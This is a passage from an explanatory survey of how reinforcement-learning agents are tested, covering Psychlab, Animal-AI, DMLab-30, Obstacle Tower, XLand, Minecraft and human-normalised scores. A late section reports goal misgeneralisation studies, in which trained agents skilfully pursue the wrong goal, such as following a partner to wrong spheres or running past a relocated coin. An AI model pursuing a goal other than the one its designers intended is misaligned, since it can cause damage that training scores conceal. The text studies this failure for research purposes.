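Another task uses Glass patterns, in which pairs of dots are aligned along invisible circles so that the viewer sees a swirl. The experimenter adds random dots until the swirl disappears. Both UNREAL and the person needed about half of the pattern to be intact to reach 75% accuracy. When each pair had one white and one black dot, neither could reliably see the swirl. Psychologists already knew that people have this difficulty, but nobody had designed UNREAL to share it. The agent's poor eyesight did not hurt it here, perhaps because errors about single pairs average out over the whole pattern.

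All of the human results in the study come from one expert observer, who was also one of its authors. One person is enough to show that a picture contains usable information, but not how much thresholds vary among people, so the close match on Glass patterns could be partly luck. The comparison between the person's results at high and low resolution is also flawed because the game window grew with the resolution, so the person saw a larger picture as well as a sharper one.

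### An agent that learns about large objects first

In the simplest Psychlab task, the agent has to look at a letter E that appears in one of two places. The UNREAL agent learned this much faster when the letter was large. This is probably because image networks apply the same small filters all over the image and add up the corrections from every position, so a larger object produces a larger correction at each step. Leibo and colleagues expect the same effect in any agent that uses such filters and updates its network in step with the game.

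An agent that learns about large objects first can keep choosing them even when smaller ones are worth more. In a second version of the task, looking at the object on the left earned 2 points and looking at the one on the right earned 1. When both were the same size, the UNREAL agent tended to learn to choose the left one. When the less valuable object was larger, the agent tended to settle on it. Anyone who saw only the score might conclude that the agent could not tell the objects apart or could not compare rewards.

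This finding suggested a way to improve the agent. The human eye sees most sharply at its centre, the fovea. Leibo and colleagues imitated this by having the engine draw the view at 168 × 168 pixels, then discarding rows and columns, mostly towards the edges, until 84 × 84 were left. Objects in the middle of the view then take up more of the agent's input, while the network stays the same size. Players in DeepMind Lab's laser-tag levels usually centre the opponent before firing, so the change should help there, and it raised UNREAL's score on all eight levels.

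An experiment on letters thus led to better results in levels that were not designed for it. This does not prove that object size was the reason, because UNREAL had poor visual acuity and the fovea also gives the agent more detail about distant opponents.

### Equal scores from different methods

In visual search, the agent looks for a target among other items, such as a magenta T among other letters. When the target differs only in colour or only in orientation, people find it equally fast however many items there are. When they have to combine the two features to identify it, each additional item adds to the time. The human observer showed both effects, which is evidence that the virtual laboratory works like a real one. UNREAL and the person were both almost perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. But UNREAL's reaction time never depended on the number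 of items, even when it had to combine features, as one would expect from a network that processes the whole image at once.

Psychlab measures reaction times in game steps. A person plays at 60 steps per second, and the same person would get different numbers at 30. Leibo and colleagues therefore compare only the shapes of the reaction-time curves, not the times themselves.

UNREAL performed at chance on three other tasks, even in the easiest conditions. In motion discrimination, some dots drift in one direction while others move at random, and the agent must report the main direction. In change detection, it must say whether an array of shapes has changed after a pause. In object tracking, it must follow some of several identical moving circles. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the agent has great difficulty combining information over time, despite its LSTM.

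If an agent fails at every difficulty, the test gives no threshold. The agent may lack the ability, or it may never have worked out what the task was. People are told the instructions, whereas UNREAL had to work them out from rewards. Monkeys also learn such tasks from rewards, but their trainers teach them in stages. Researchers who taught macaques the motion task first rewarded them for looking at a point, then for looking at a single target, then for doing so among moving dots, and finally for judging the direction of motion. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a similar sequence might work for agents. Better memory can also help, as the picture-recognition scores in DeepMind's later memory tests showed.

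### Arenas modelled on animal experiments

Psychologists cannot give animals instructions either. They hide food so that, as far as possible, only an animal with a certain ability will find it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists the requirements for such a test. The animal must already meet the test's basic demands, such as being able to move and wanting food. Success must require the ability under study, and the experimenter must remove other clues, such as the smell of food in a maze.

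Animal-AI applies these rules in Unity, using the ML-Agents toolkit. The agent is a ball, 1 unit wide, in a fenced arena of 40 × 40 units. It can roll forwards and backwards and turn 6 degrees at a time. It receives camera images and its own speed. Green food ends the episode, yellow food usually does not, and red balls subtract points. The arena can also contain walls, transparent walls, tunnels, ramps, boxes to push, and red zones that end the episode in failure. The experimenter can switch off the lights, which turns the agent's camera images black.

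A text file lists the contents of each arena, and the program chooses a random value for any property the file leaves out, such as the position of a wall. Random placement can spoil a test without warning, because the program never lets two objects overlap and omits any object for which it finds no free place in 20 attempts. In a crowded arena, the last objects in the file are the most likely to be missing.

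Here is a simplified arena for testing object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight:

```
arena:     time limit 500 steps, pass mark 0
agent:     on a platform, unable to move for the first 60 steps
divider:   a wall between the left and right halves of the arena
screens:   one opaque wall in each half, both tall enough to hide the food
food:      green, size 1, on top of the divider, rolling off to the left
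```

The agent watches the food drop behind the left screen. Once it is free to move, it must leave the platform on one side and can't climb back up, so it can choose only once. It loses 1/500 of a point per step and gains 1 point for the food, so its total exceeds the pass mark only if it reaches the food in time.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

The organisers released the arenas in 2019 but kept the tests secret. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports on the competition, in which 60 teams spent four months training agents for those tests. Teams could build any training arenas they liked, but when they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed. There were 300 tasks in three variations each, mostly copies of published animal experiments.

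For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that adds up the colours on the left and right of the image, then steers towards food and away from danger. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The last two columns cover only the agents that beat this program's total.

| Tests | Example | Colour-summing program | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Fetch visible food | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
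| Y-mazes | Choose the better of two visible rewards | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | Go round a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Empty every arm of a star-shaped maze | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | Infer that food must be behind the one wall that could hide it | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
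| Support and gravity | Predict where falling food will end up | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the side with more food | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | Push or pull an object to get food | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed appearance | Solve earlier tasks in new colours | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights out | Continue in the dark | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

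The program's scores show which tests are poor measures of the ability they are named after. It passed 41.1% of the numerosity tests, slightly more than the average trained agent, without counting anything, because more food usually means more food-coloured pixels. A score of about 40% is therefore no evidence that an agent can count. The tests of detours, spatial elimination and object permanence are much better measures, because heading for visible food never passes them.

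In the gravity tests, the average agent did worse than the program. Crosby and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, presumably because the food in their training arenas had mostly lain on the ground. Someone who saw only the scores would have wrongly attributed these agents' failures to poor physical understanding rather than to perception.

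Denys Makoviichuk's winning agent, Trrrrr, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method, with an LSTM. Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, watched how the agent failed, and adjusted the arenas and rewards in response. One change, a small reward for upward speed, led the agent to seek out ramps.

### Controls for one ability

Even a pass in the object-permanence arena above has several possible explanations. Suppose that four agents follow different rules, carry them out perfectly and guess when their rule gives no answer. The food goes left in half of the trials and right in the other half. The agents would pass these percentages of three versions of the test:

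| Version | Guesses | Heads for visible food | Goes where it last saw food | Works out where the food must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screens, so the food stays in view | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| As written | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Lights out while the food rolls, and one screen too low to hide it | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The version without screens is a control. An agent that fails it has trouble seeing, moving or wanting food, so its failure in the other versions is not evidence about object permanence. The version as written detects an agent that follows only visible food, but not one that goes to the last place it saw food. The version with the lights out distinguishes this second agent from one that reasons about the food. Its low screen comes from animal research, where experimenters use two screens, one of them too small for the object to fit behind.

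But an agent that prefers tall screens can also pass the lights-out version. Putting food in front of the low screen would expose that preference, unless the agent goes to visible food first and chooses the tall screen only when it sees none. Each control excludes some rules, but a network with enough training can learn a combination of rules that passes them all.

Making a test harder does not always make it a better test of the ability. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) describes a variant of the testbed in which the agent has limbs. Its object-permanence test also has food moving behind a wall, with a hole on the wrong side, and the food moves faster at higher difficulty. Faster food is harder to see and follow, so scores may fall because of perception rather than object permanence. Keeping the food hidden for longer would demand more of the agent's memory.

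### Children, newer agents and language models

Beyret and colleagues estimated human performance on the tests at close to 100%. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) tested this by giving 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. It compared 52 children with 30 competition agents that had each passed at least two of the four easiest tasks.

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. A score of 100% is impossible because both lose points with every step. They did about equally well at fetching food and choosing between rewards, but the children were significantly better in the other eight levels, including detours and object permanence. Every age group beat the agents, with few clear differences between the ages. Both children and agents did badly at tool use, though at least six children solved each of the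 40 tasks.

The low tool-use scores suggest that tests that look easy can be hard. Researchers who study animals use the word "anthropofabulation" for exaggerating human abilities when setting a standard for other species. For example, children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10 years old, although a crow has done it. The agent in Animal-AI is also a ball without hands, so the controls may make tool use harder.

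Other features of the comparison could have widened or narrowed the gap. The children had twice as long per task, to allow for slower reactions and a poorer picture in the browser. They played at home without supervision, and only 59 of the 107 who started finished all the tasks, so the final group may have been unusually capable or patient. The children's scores fell into two loose clusters related to their experience with video games, which suggests that the scores partly reflect skill with the controls. These points matter less for object permanence than for overall scores, because the same children and agents did equally well on the simplest tasks.

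The study also found signs that the agents used shortcuts. Painting the walls, floor and ceiling in odd colours significantly changed their scores on a simple navigation task. The evidence from a Y-shaped maze is weaker. The agents' results on it differed significantly from those on one variant (p = 0.03) but not from those on another (p = 0.054), and p-values this close are little evidence that one variant was harder than the other.

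In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a paper on a later version of the testbed, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained two agents on some of the tests themselves. Dreamer-v3, a newer version of Dreamer, and an agent based on PPO practised on one variation of each of the 300 tasks for 25 million steps in total. Their scores on all 900 tests would have placed Dreamer-v3 25th out of 64 in the competition and the PPO agent 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random. Trrrrr had done far better without seeing the tests, after 70 million steps in its designer's own arenas. This suggests that well-chosen training arenas can matter more than access to the tests, though the agents also differed in design and training length.

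Object permanence was hard for every agent in this comparison and for the children too. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses three object-permanence tests and a range of control tasks. It again compares PPO and Dreamer-v3 with children, and adds random agents and hand-written programs. The children did well throughout, while the trained agents had mixed results. Only the children's results across tests and controls fit robust object permanence. Since children can do well on purpose-built tests, their difficulty with the original ones probably had other causes, such as complicated layouts.

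Researchers have also begun testing language models that can process images in the same arenas. Voudouris and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mecattaf and others as an example of the direct comparison with human players that the testbed allows. An experimenter can explain the task to a language model in words, which removes the handicap UNREAL had in Psychlab. But the tests and the animal studies behind them have long been public, so a model may have read about an experiment before being tested on it. For this reason, Crosby and colleagues planned a new set of hidden tests when they published the original 900.

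### Working out abilities from patterns of success

Researchers can give an agent many tests that need different mixtures of abilities and infer its strengths and weaknesses from the pattern of results, instead of designing a test that needs only one ability. If an agent fails to find hidden food but does well in complicated mazes and in memory tests, its weakness is probably object permanence. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*.

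The researcher first describes each test by its demands, such as how far away the food is and how small it is. The next step is to write down how these demands and the agent's abilities together determine the chance of success. For simple food-fetching tasks, leaving out a few terms, the formula is

P(success) = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Take an agent with a navigation ability of 2.5 and a vision ability of 0.92, and food with a smallness of 0.5. If the distance is 1.5, the two factors are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(0.42) = 0.60, so the chance of success is 0.44. At a distance of 4, the first factor drops to 0.18 and the chance to 0.11. The formula multiplies the factors because excellent steering cannot make up for not seeing the food. The full version also includes a preference for left or right, a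 penalty for food behind the agent, and random noise.

A computer program then runs the formula in reverse. Starting with no strong assumption about the abilities, it finds the range of values that would best explain the agent's successes and failures. It needs only one agent's results, whereas most methods in human psychology compare many people.

Burden and colleagues estimated ability profiles for 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, using their results on 69 simple tasks. An agent called Juohmaru passed 54% of the tasks and failed more often as the food got smaller or further away. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3. Another agent, sparklemotion, passed 36%, but its success depended little on the food's size or distance. Its estimated navigation ability was only 0.40, and the method attributed more of its results to noise. The profiles also predicted results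 on tests not used to estimate them. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, these predictions were better than those based on overall pass rate.

Nobody knows the true abilities of those agents, so good predictions do not prove that the profiles are right. To check, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One simulated results on an object-permanence battery for 30 imaginary agents with known strengths and weaknesses. The other tried to recover these profiles without having seen them, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at finding specific weaknesses in agents that did have object permanence.

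The method did not detect the "fraudsters", imaginary agents that imitated object permanence with a simpler rule, such as going to the place where the food was last visible. Its formula had no term for such a rule. It also had no term for the type of task, so the method misjudged an agent that could find hidden food only under cups. Because only the cup tests had no platforms, the method concluded that this agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. A researcher can fix both problems by adding terms, but only after thinking of them. Even then, no statistical method can tell real tracking from going to the last visible place if both earn the same results on every test.

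### What a pass shows about a trained agent

Chicks only a few days old can find an object that has moved out of sight. Psychologists take this seriously because chicks that young have had little chance to learn a special rule for the experiment. For the same reason, they usually count only an animal's first encounter with a new test. An agent such as Trrrrr has had far more practice. Its 70 million training steps amount to about 117,000 attempts at 600 steps each, so it could have learned even an elaborate rule that happened to work.

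A pass can still be informative after long training. The competition's tests were secret, so Trrrrr cannot have memorised the answers. Passing several variations of an unseen test shows that the agent has a rule that works beyond its training arenas, but not how general the rule is or where it came from. Trrrrr sought out ramps because its designer had rewarded upward speed, so its success with them is partly due to the designer's understanding of ramps.

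Beyret and colleagues point out that an AI system can have one ability without another that accompanies it in animals. A person who sees an animal find hidden food may reasonably expect it to recognise the same food on a ledge, since animals need both skills to survive. An agent's skills depend on its training arenas, and many competition entrants could not recognise food above a certain height in their view. We can therefore infer less about an agent than about an animal from the same score on an object permanence test.

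The animal tests have their own weaknesses, which carry over to agents. The radial mazes in Animal-AI have several arms with food at the end of each, and the agent passes if it collects all the food in time. This is supposed to require remembering which arms are already empty, but here too an agent can enter every arm by following the walls, without any memory. Crosby and colleagues cite a study of two fish species that solve such mazes partly by fixed routines. Some animals also get far more practice than the typical child or chick. Leibo and colleagues note that monkeys can train for months on tasks that people learn within an hour, so slow habit learning may explain some of the monkeys' results. They consider agents more comparable to these monkeys than to human volunteers.

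Failures need as much caution as passes, because a result can depend on how the agent was trained. Voudouris and colleagues adapted a classic experiment in which an animal presses a lever to get food. Their agent must press a button and then fetch the food that appears. Dreamer-v3 did significantly better when training started it right in front of the button and moved its starting point further away in stages. A researcher who had trained it only on the final task would have underestimated what the same design could learn. Children, by contrast, can often work out a new task while they are playing it. According to AIhub's *Exploring exploration* (2020), children explore to learn quickly on the spot, whereas exploration bonuses in RL mostly give agents varied experience during training.

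Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, recommend using the methods of animal research to avoid overstating or understating what AI systems can do. For trained agents, this means reporting the training arenas and any extra rewards along with the test results. In an example from Beyret and colleagues, one agent learns with PPO in one set of arenas, and another learns with a different method in other arenas. If the first agent scores higher, that does not show that PPO is better, because the difference in arenas could explain the result.

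## Do agents learn the task or only the training levels?

An agent can score highly on its training levels either by learning a skill, such as finding keys and opening doors, or by storing a separate solution for every level, as the memoryless agent in the small fixed-goal maze probably did. Both approaches earn the same points on those levels, so a researcher has to change something and test again to tell which one the agent used.

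What the researcher changes determines what the result can show:

| New in the test | What stops working | What can still earn points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A fixed sequence of moves | A stored map of the level |
| Layout | A stored map of the level | Habits that suit every level of this type, such as following walls |
| Appearance | Rules tied to particular colours, textures or lighting | Routines for one familiar set of goals |
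| Rules or goals | A routine for one game | Routines that cover every kind of rule met in training |

The agents that perform best in unseen mazes have handled new layouts, but they could still fail if the walls were a different color.

### DMLab-30: one agent, thirty tasks

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced DMLab-30, a set of thirty DeepMind Lab tasks that tests an agent's breadth. The tasks include navigation, laser tag against bots, written instructions, outdoor landscapes and Psychlab experiments. A single network plays all of them and has to work out from what it sees which task it is in.

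After training, the researchers froze the network and ran 500 episodes of each task. They converted each task's result to the human-normalised scale, capped it at 100, and averaged the thirty scores. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that without the cap, an agent could raise its average by using superhuman reaction times to score very highly on a few tasks.

The IMPALA agent scored 49.4%, against 23.8% for an older method called A3C. Thirty specialists, each trained on a single task, averaged 44.5%. Espeholt and colleagues conclude that practice on one task helped with others. However, the 49.4% agent also had its training settings adjusted automatically as it learned. A fairer comparison is with the single agent trained without those adjustments, which scored 46.5%, two points above the specialists.

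The individual tasks differ much more than the averages. In a task where the agent must pick the object that a sentence describes, the single agent scored 593, the specialist 325 and the human 390. In an outdoor task with a large map that never changes, the specialist reached 94% of the human level and the single agent 29%. When the map varied, the specialist reached 82% and the single agent 62%. The gap may be wider on the fixed map because a specialist can devote its whole network to storing that map.

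DMLab-30 is a weaker test of generalisation than its variety suggests. Many of its tasks generate their layouts randomly, so an agent does meet unfamiliar mazes. *Sample Factory* (2020), which describes a fast training system, supplies ready-made levels and generates new ones when training has used them all. But only two of the thirty tasks have a separate version for testing. On the test version of one, "exploit deferred effects", the specialist reached 9% of the human level and the single agent 3%. Without the scores on the training version, it is unclear whether the agents failed to carry over what they had learned or never learned the task.

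### Obstacle Tower: new floors, new styles

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a Unity game built to measure whether agents learn the task or only the training levels. The player sees the character from behind and climbs a tower by finding the stairs on each floor. Higher floors add locked doors, keys, enemies and puzzles in which the player pushes a block to a target. A timer runs throughout, and falling into a pit ends the episode. A program generates the floor plans, rooms, lighting and visual style from a random seed, so each seed gives a different tower.

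The researchers trained agents with two standard learning methods, PPO and Rainbow (a successor of deep Q-learning), for 20 million steps each. For each method, one agent trained on a single tower and another on 100 towers. For comparison, fifteen Unity Technologies employees played after five minutes of practice. The table shows the average number of floors completed.

| Player | One fixed tower | New towers | New towers in a new style |
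|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on 1 tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 1 tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

A Rainbow agent trained on one tower scored 7.0 floors there but only 1.0 on new towers, where a Rainbow agent trained on 100 towers scored 3.4. Juliani and colleagues think the first agent had probably memorised the way to the key and the locked door. Anyone who tested only on its training tower would have chosen it over the agent that did better on new towers.

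The better agent fell from 3.4 floors to 0.8 in the new visual style. The second and third columns both use new towers, so this drop comes from the change of style. People also did worse in the new style, but they still completed more than nine floors. They had a lifetime's experience with doors and keys, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly people and networks learn from the same starting point.

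The agents trained on 100 towers got stuck at floor 5, where locked doors first appear. Juliani and colleagues suggest that the agents lacked long-term memory and so could not remember which doors they had found locked. A later result makes this explanation less certain. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues describe a fairly simple network with no recurrent memory that came seventh in a public contest on the tower. It learned from scratch, while most of the top entries had used human demonstrations or extra rewards.

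### XLand: new goals

The goal in Obstacle Tower is always to climb, but in XLand, which DeepMind built with its own Unity framework, the goal changes as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines an XLand task as a generated landscape, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies. Goals are combinations of simple statements that the engine can check, such as "hold the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". In hide and seek, one player's goal is "I see the opponent" and the other's is "the opponent does not see me". An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is true. It receives the camera image, its own goal and a signal of whether it is holding something. It does not see its reward, so it has to judge whether it has succeeded.

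By the end, the agent had trained on about 700,000 different games. A program kept adjusting the mix of tasks to the agent's current ability, because most randomly chosen tasks were too hard or too easy to learn from.

The researchers tested the agent on 11,746 held-out tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of landscape and game with seven other players. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so they divided each by a reference score, the best result that a set of trained agents could achieve in that game. The final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of the tasks. In nine tasks out of ten it reached at least 82% of the reference score, and its median was 112%. The median can exceed 100% because the reference is not the highest possible score.

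The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough for a task to count. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining 5% consisted of tasks that people could not solve either, such as making an unwilling opponent pick up an object, and one task with a physics bug, so those failures don't count against the agent.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them very unlike anything in training. In one, the target stood on a high floor with no ramp, which the training generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it in place with a gadget, and walked up. The paper leaves open whether the agent was searching for a ramp or just throwing things around because nothing else had worked. It failed when the task needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms it could not escape, and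 training had never included an inescapable place.

The agent's earlier training helped it learn the handwritten tasks quickly. On a selection of these tasks, it earned about 39% of the theoretical maximum of 900 without any practice. After 30 minutes of training on each task, it earned 77%, while a new network trained for the same time earned 9%. The extra training also enabled the agent to lure a follower onto a particular floor, a task it had never managed before.

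### Adapting within minutes

Thirty minutes of training here means 100 million steps. DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), describes an agent called AdA that has to learn a new task during the test while its network stays frozen.

The new version of XLand adds rules that change from task to task. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets but the agent's memory does not, so better results on later attempts are a sign of memory, as faster return trips were in the mazes.

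DeepMind's agent AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. In a comparison on 30 handwritten tasks, both AdA and human players improved over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as steeply. Because the players complained of lag, the researchers also drew a second graph that scaled each side by its own best score. That graph compares how fast people and the agent improved, but it can't show which of them played better.

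AdA failed at a task called Spacer Tool, which people solved. It requires using one object to move another, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. So even with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, what the agent could learn quickly depended on what its training had contained. In the same study, an agent with access to 25 billion training tasks did better on held-out tasks than an identical agent with access to 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network. Apparently, a large network can overfit even to 200 million tasks.

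### The Minecraft diamond

The diamond task in Minecraft instead tests a long chain of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The player starts with nothing on a new, randomly generated map each time, but the steps to a diamond stay the same. The player gathers wood and turns it into planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts for an iron pickaxe, and the iron pickaxe can mine a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, discussed below, puts the average time for experienced players at 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

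The MineRL contests made obtaining a diamond in Minecraft a standard challenge. According to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020), entrants had 15 minutes of game time per attempt, less than the human average, and could train on only 8 million frames. The organisers supplied recordings of human play. They also changed the game's textures between rounds, which made it harder to rely on the look of particular blocks. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond.

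The organisers repeated the contest in 2020 and 2021. In the last round, they added an easier track that allowed any method, including handwritten rules, and entrants in that track did get a diamond (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*).

Dreamer, the world-model agent from the maze tests, was the first to find diamonds without human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the agent, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025. Two features of the set-up made the task easier.

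Milestone rewards helped Dreamer find diamonds in Minecraft. It earned a reward for each of twelve items, from the first log to the diamond. If an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of stumbling on each step after completing the one before, it will reach the diamond about once in a trillion attempts. With a reward only for the diamond, it would have almost nothing to learn from. With a reward for every item, it gets some reward in one attempt out of ten, learns that step, and can then stumble on the next. But the milestones also supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover, such as that a furnace is worth making. The MineRL contests had used milestones too, with larger rewards for later items, so milestones alone don't explain Dreamer's success.

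The second is simplified controls. Dreamer chose from a short list of actions and could craft an item with a single command, whereas a human player opens a menu and drags materials into the right squares with the mouse. The Dreamer experiments also changed the rule for when an episode ends, so their results aren't directly comparable with the contest's.

Dreamer learned without human examples but used simplified controls, whereas its successor, Dreamer 4, learned with mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 trained only on recordings of 2,500 hours of play by paid contractors and never practised in the game itself. It obtained diamonds, but only in a small share of its 60-minute test episodes.

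The highest success rates now come from pretrained language models, which already know Minecraft's recipes from their training text. Their results are poor evidence about learning by trial and error, but they show how hard the rest of the task is. *EviCraft* (2026) tested models whose only information about the game world was what they had perceived in it. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a diamond in 72% of its runs, and a group of smaller "Flash" models did so in 32% to 40%. When the researchers let the Flash models read the engine state of the surrounding area, including blocks they could not see, their success rates rose to between 76% and 94%. The models knew the same recipes in both cases, so the difference comes from finding diamonds hidden in rock. Doubling the time budget helped much less, raising one Flash model's rate from 32% to 46%.

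Researchers have also begun to treat mining a diamond as an early stage of a longer task. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) lists ten milestones for mining a diamond from scratch and fourteen more for defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. In *EviCraft*, none of Kimi's runs without access to the engine state reached the Nether, a world that players must visit on the way to the dragon.

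### The right skill and the wrong goal

The agents discussed so far failed in new levels because some skill did not carry over. An agent can also fail by keeping its skill but using it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes this failure in an agent that colleagues at DeepMind had trained for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022).

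The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns points for the correct next sphere and loses points for a wrong one. During training, a partner controlled by the program often visits the spheres in the correct order, then disappears at some point. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

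For the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it round the obstacles as skilfully as before and lost points at nearly every stop. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, which usually ends up near zero. The trained agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake and try another order.

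No one could have detected this from the training score. The partner was always right in training, so following it produced the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the correct order. The reward was also correct, since the designers had never rewarded following the partner. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. They say an agent has a "goal" if its behaviour fits the pursuit of something, without assuming that the network represents that goal or wishes to achieve it.

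Pursuing the wrong goal is different from losing skill. When researchers turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. That failure does little harm, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can do a lot of damage.

More varied training can help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied CoinRun, a 2D game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Trained agents ran to the end and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible, so it had only been hitting the coin by accident. When they placed the coin at random in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. This worked because they already knew which feature to vary. In a 3D world with hundreds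 of constant features, a designer has to guess which ones the agent relies on. Nobody knows how often the problem occurs, since the researchers deliberately constructed many of their examples, although the example with the partner arose unintentionally.

### What one total hides

An average score can also hide a failure on levels the agent trained on. Dreamer averaged 71.4% on DMLab-30 after 100 million steps, while IMPALA had reached 66.3% after 1 billion. But in the laser-tag task with one opponent in a large arena, Dreamer scored −0.1, barely above random play (−0.2) and far below the human score (12.7).

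Within a single level, the reward often combines outcomes that people would rather measure separately. Suppose one agent collects 40 useful items and never touches the lava, while another collects 60 and gets burned 30 times. If each item adds 1 point and each burn subtracts 1, the careful agent wins 40 to 30. If each burn subtracts only half a point, the reckless agent wins 45 to 40. The ranking depends on the penalty the designer chose, and the totals don't show how often either agent got burned.

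*HASARD* (2025) avoids this by counting the two separately. It consists of six ViZDoom environments, each at three levels of difficulty, for research on safe reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a reward r and also a cost c, which records harm or broken rules. Its task is to

maximise the expected sum of r, while keeping the expected sum of c at or below a limit d.

With a limit of five burns per episode, the careful agent in the example qualifies and the reckless one does not, however many items it collects. Counting burns separately also shows how many items the careful agent gives up for safety, in this case 20. The benchmark runs at up to 50,000 steps per second on ordinary hardware, so it is practical to train the same agent under several limits and see how its reward changes.

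## What does a comparison with human players show?

Researchers often report an agent's result as a percentage of a human's, such as the IMPALA agent's 49.4% on DMLab-30. This percentage depends on how well random play does on each level, who the human players were, and what they could see, do and practise, so 49.4% doesn't necessarily mean the agent is half as good as a person.

### How the scale works

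On the usual scale, random play is 0 and the human reference is 100:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play earns 5 points on a level, a human earns 50 and the agent earns 41, the agent's human-normalized score is 100 × (41 − 5) / (50 − 5) = 80. Using 100 × 41 / 50 would give the agent 82, but it would also give random play a score of 10 instead of 0.

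The scale is unstable when the random and human scores are close together. If random play earns 5 points and the human earns 8, an agent with 7 points scores 67 on the scale and one with 9 points scores 133. The same two-point difference would change an agent's score on the first level by only 4.4.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the reference scores that DeepMind published in 2015. For the Atari game Boxing, these are 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for a professional player. On a scale where random play is 0 and the professional is 100, each point in the game is worth 8.3. The Boxing agent of Espeholt and colleagues earned 99.96 points, or 832 on this scale. If the professional had earned three more points, the same agent would score 666.

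Very high scores on a few games can also distort an average. Espeholt and colleagues trained one agent on 57 Atari games, and its mean score was 176.9. Its median was 59.7, so it was below the human reference on more than half of the games. The capped average limits this effect. For N levels, it is

capped mean = (1/N) × Σ min(100, human-normalised score on each level)

Capping scores at human level makes little difference on DMLab-30. The IMPALA agent beat the human on only three of the thirty levels, all of them language tasks, and its 49.4% score would be about 52.8% without the cap. However, a capped score doesn't measure how far an agent has passed the human.

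### Who is the human?

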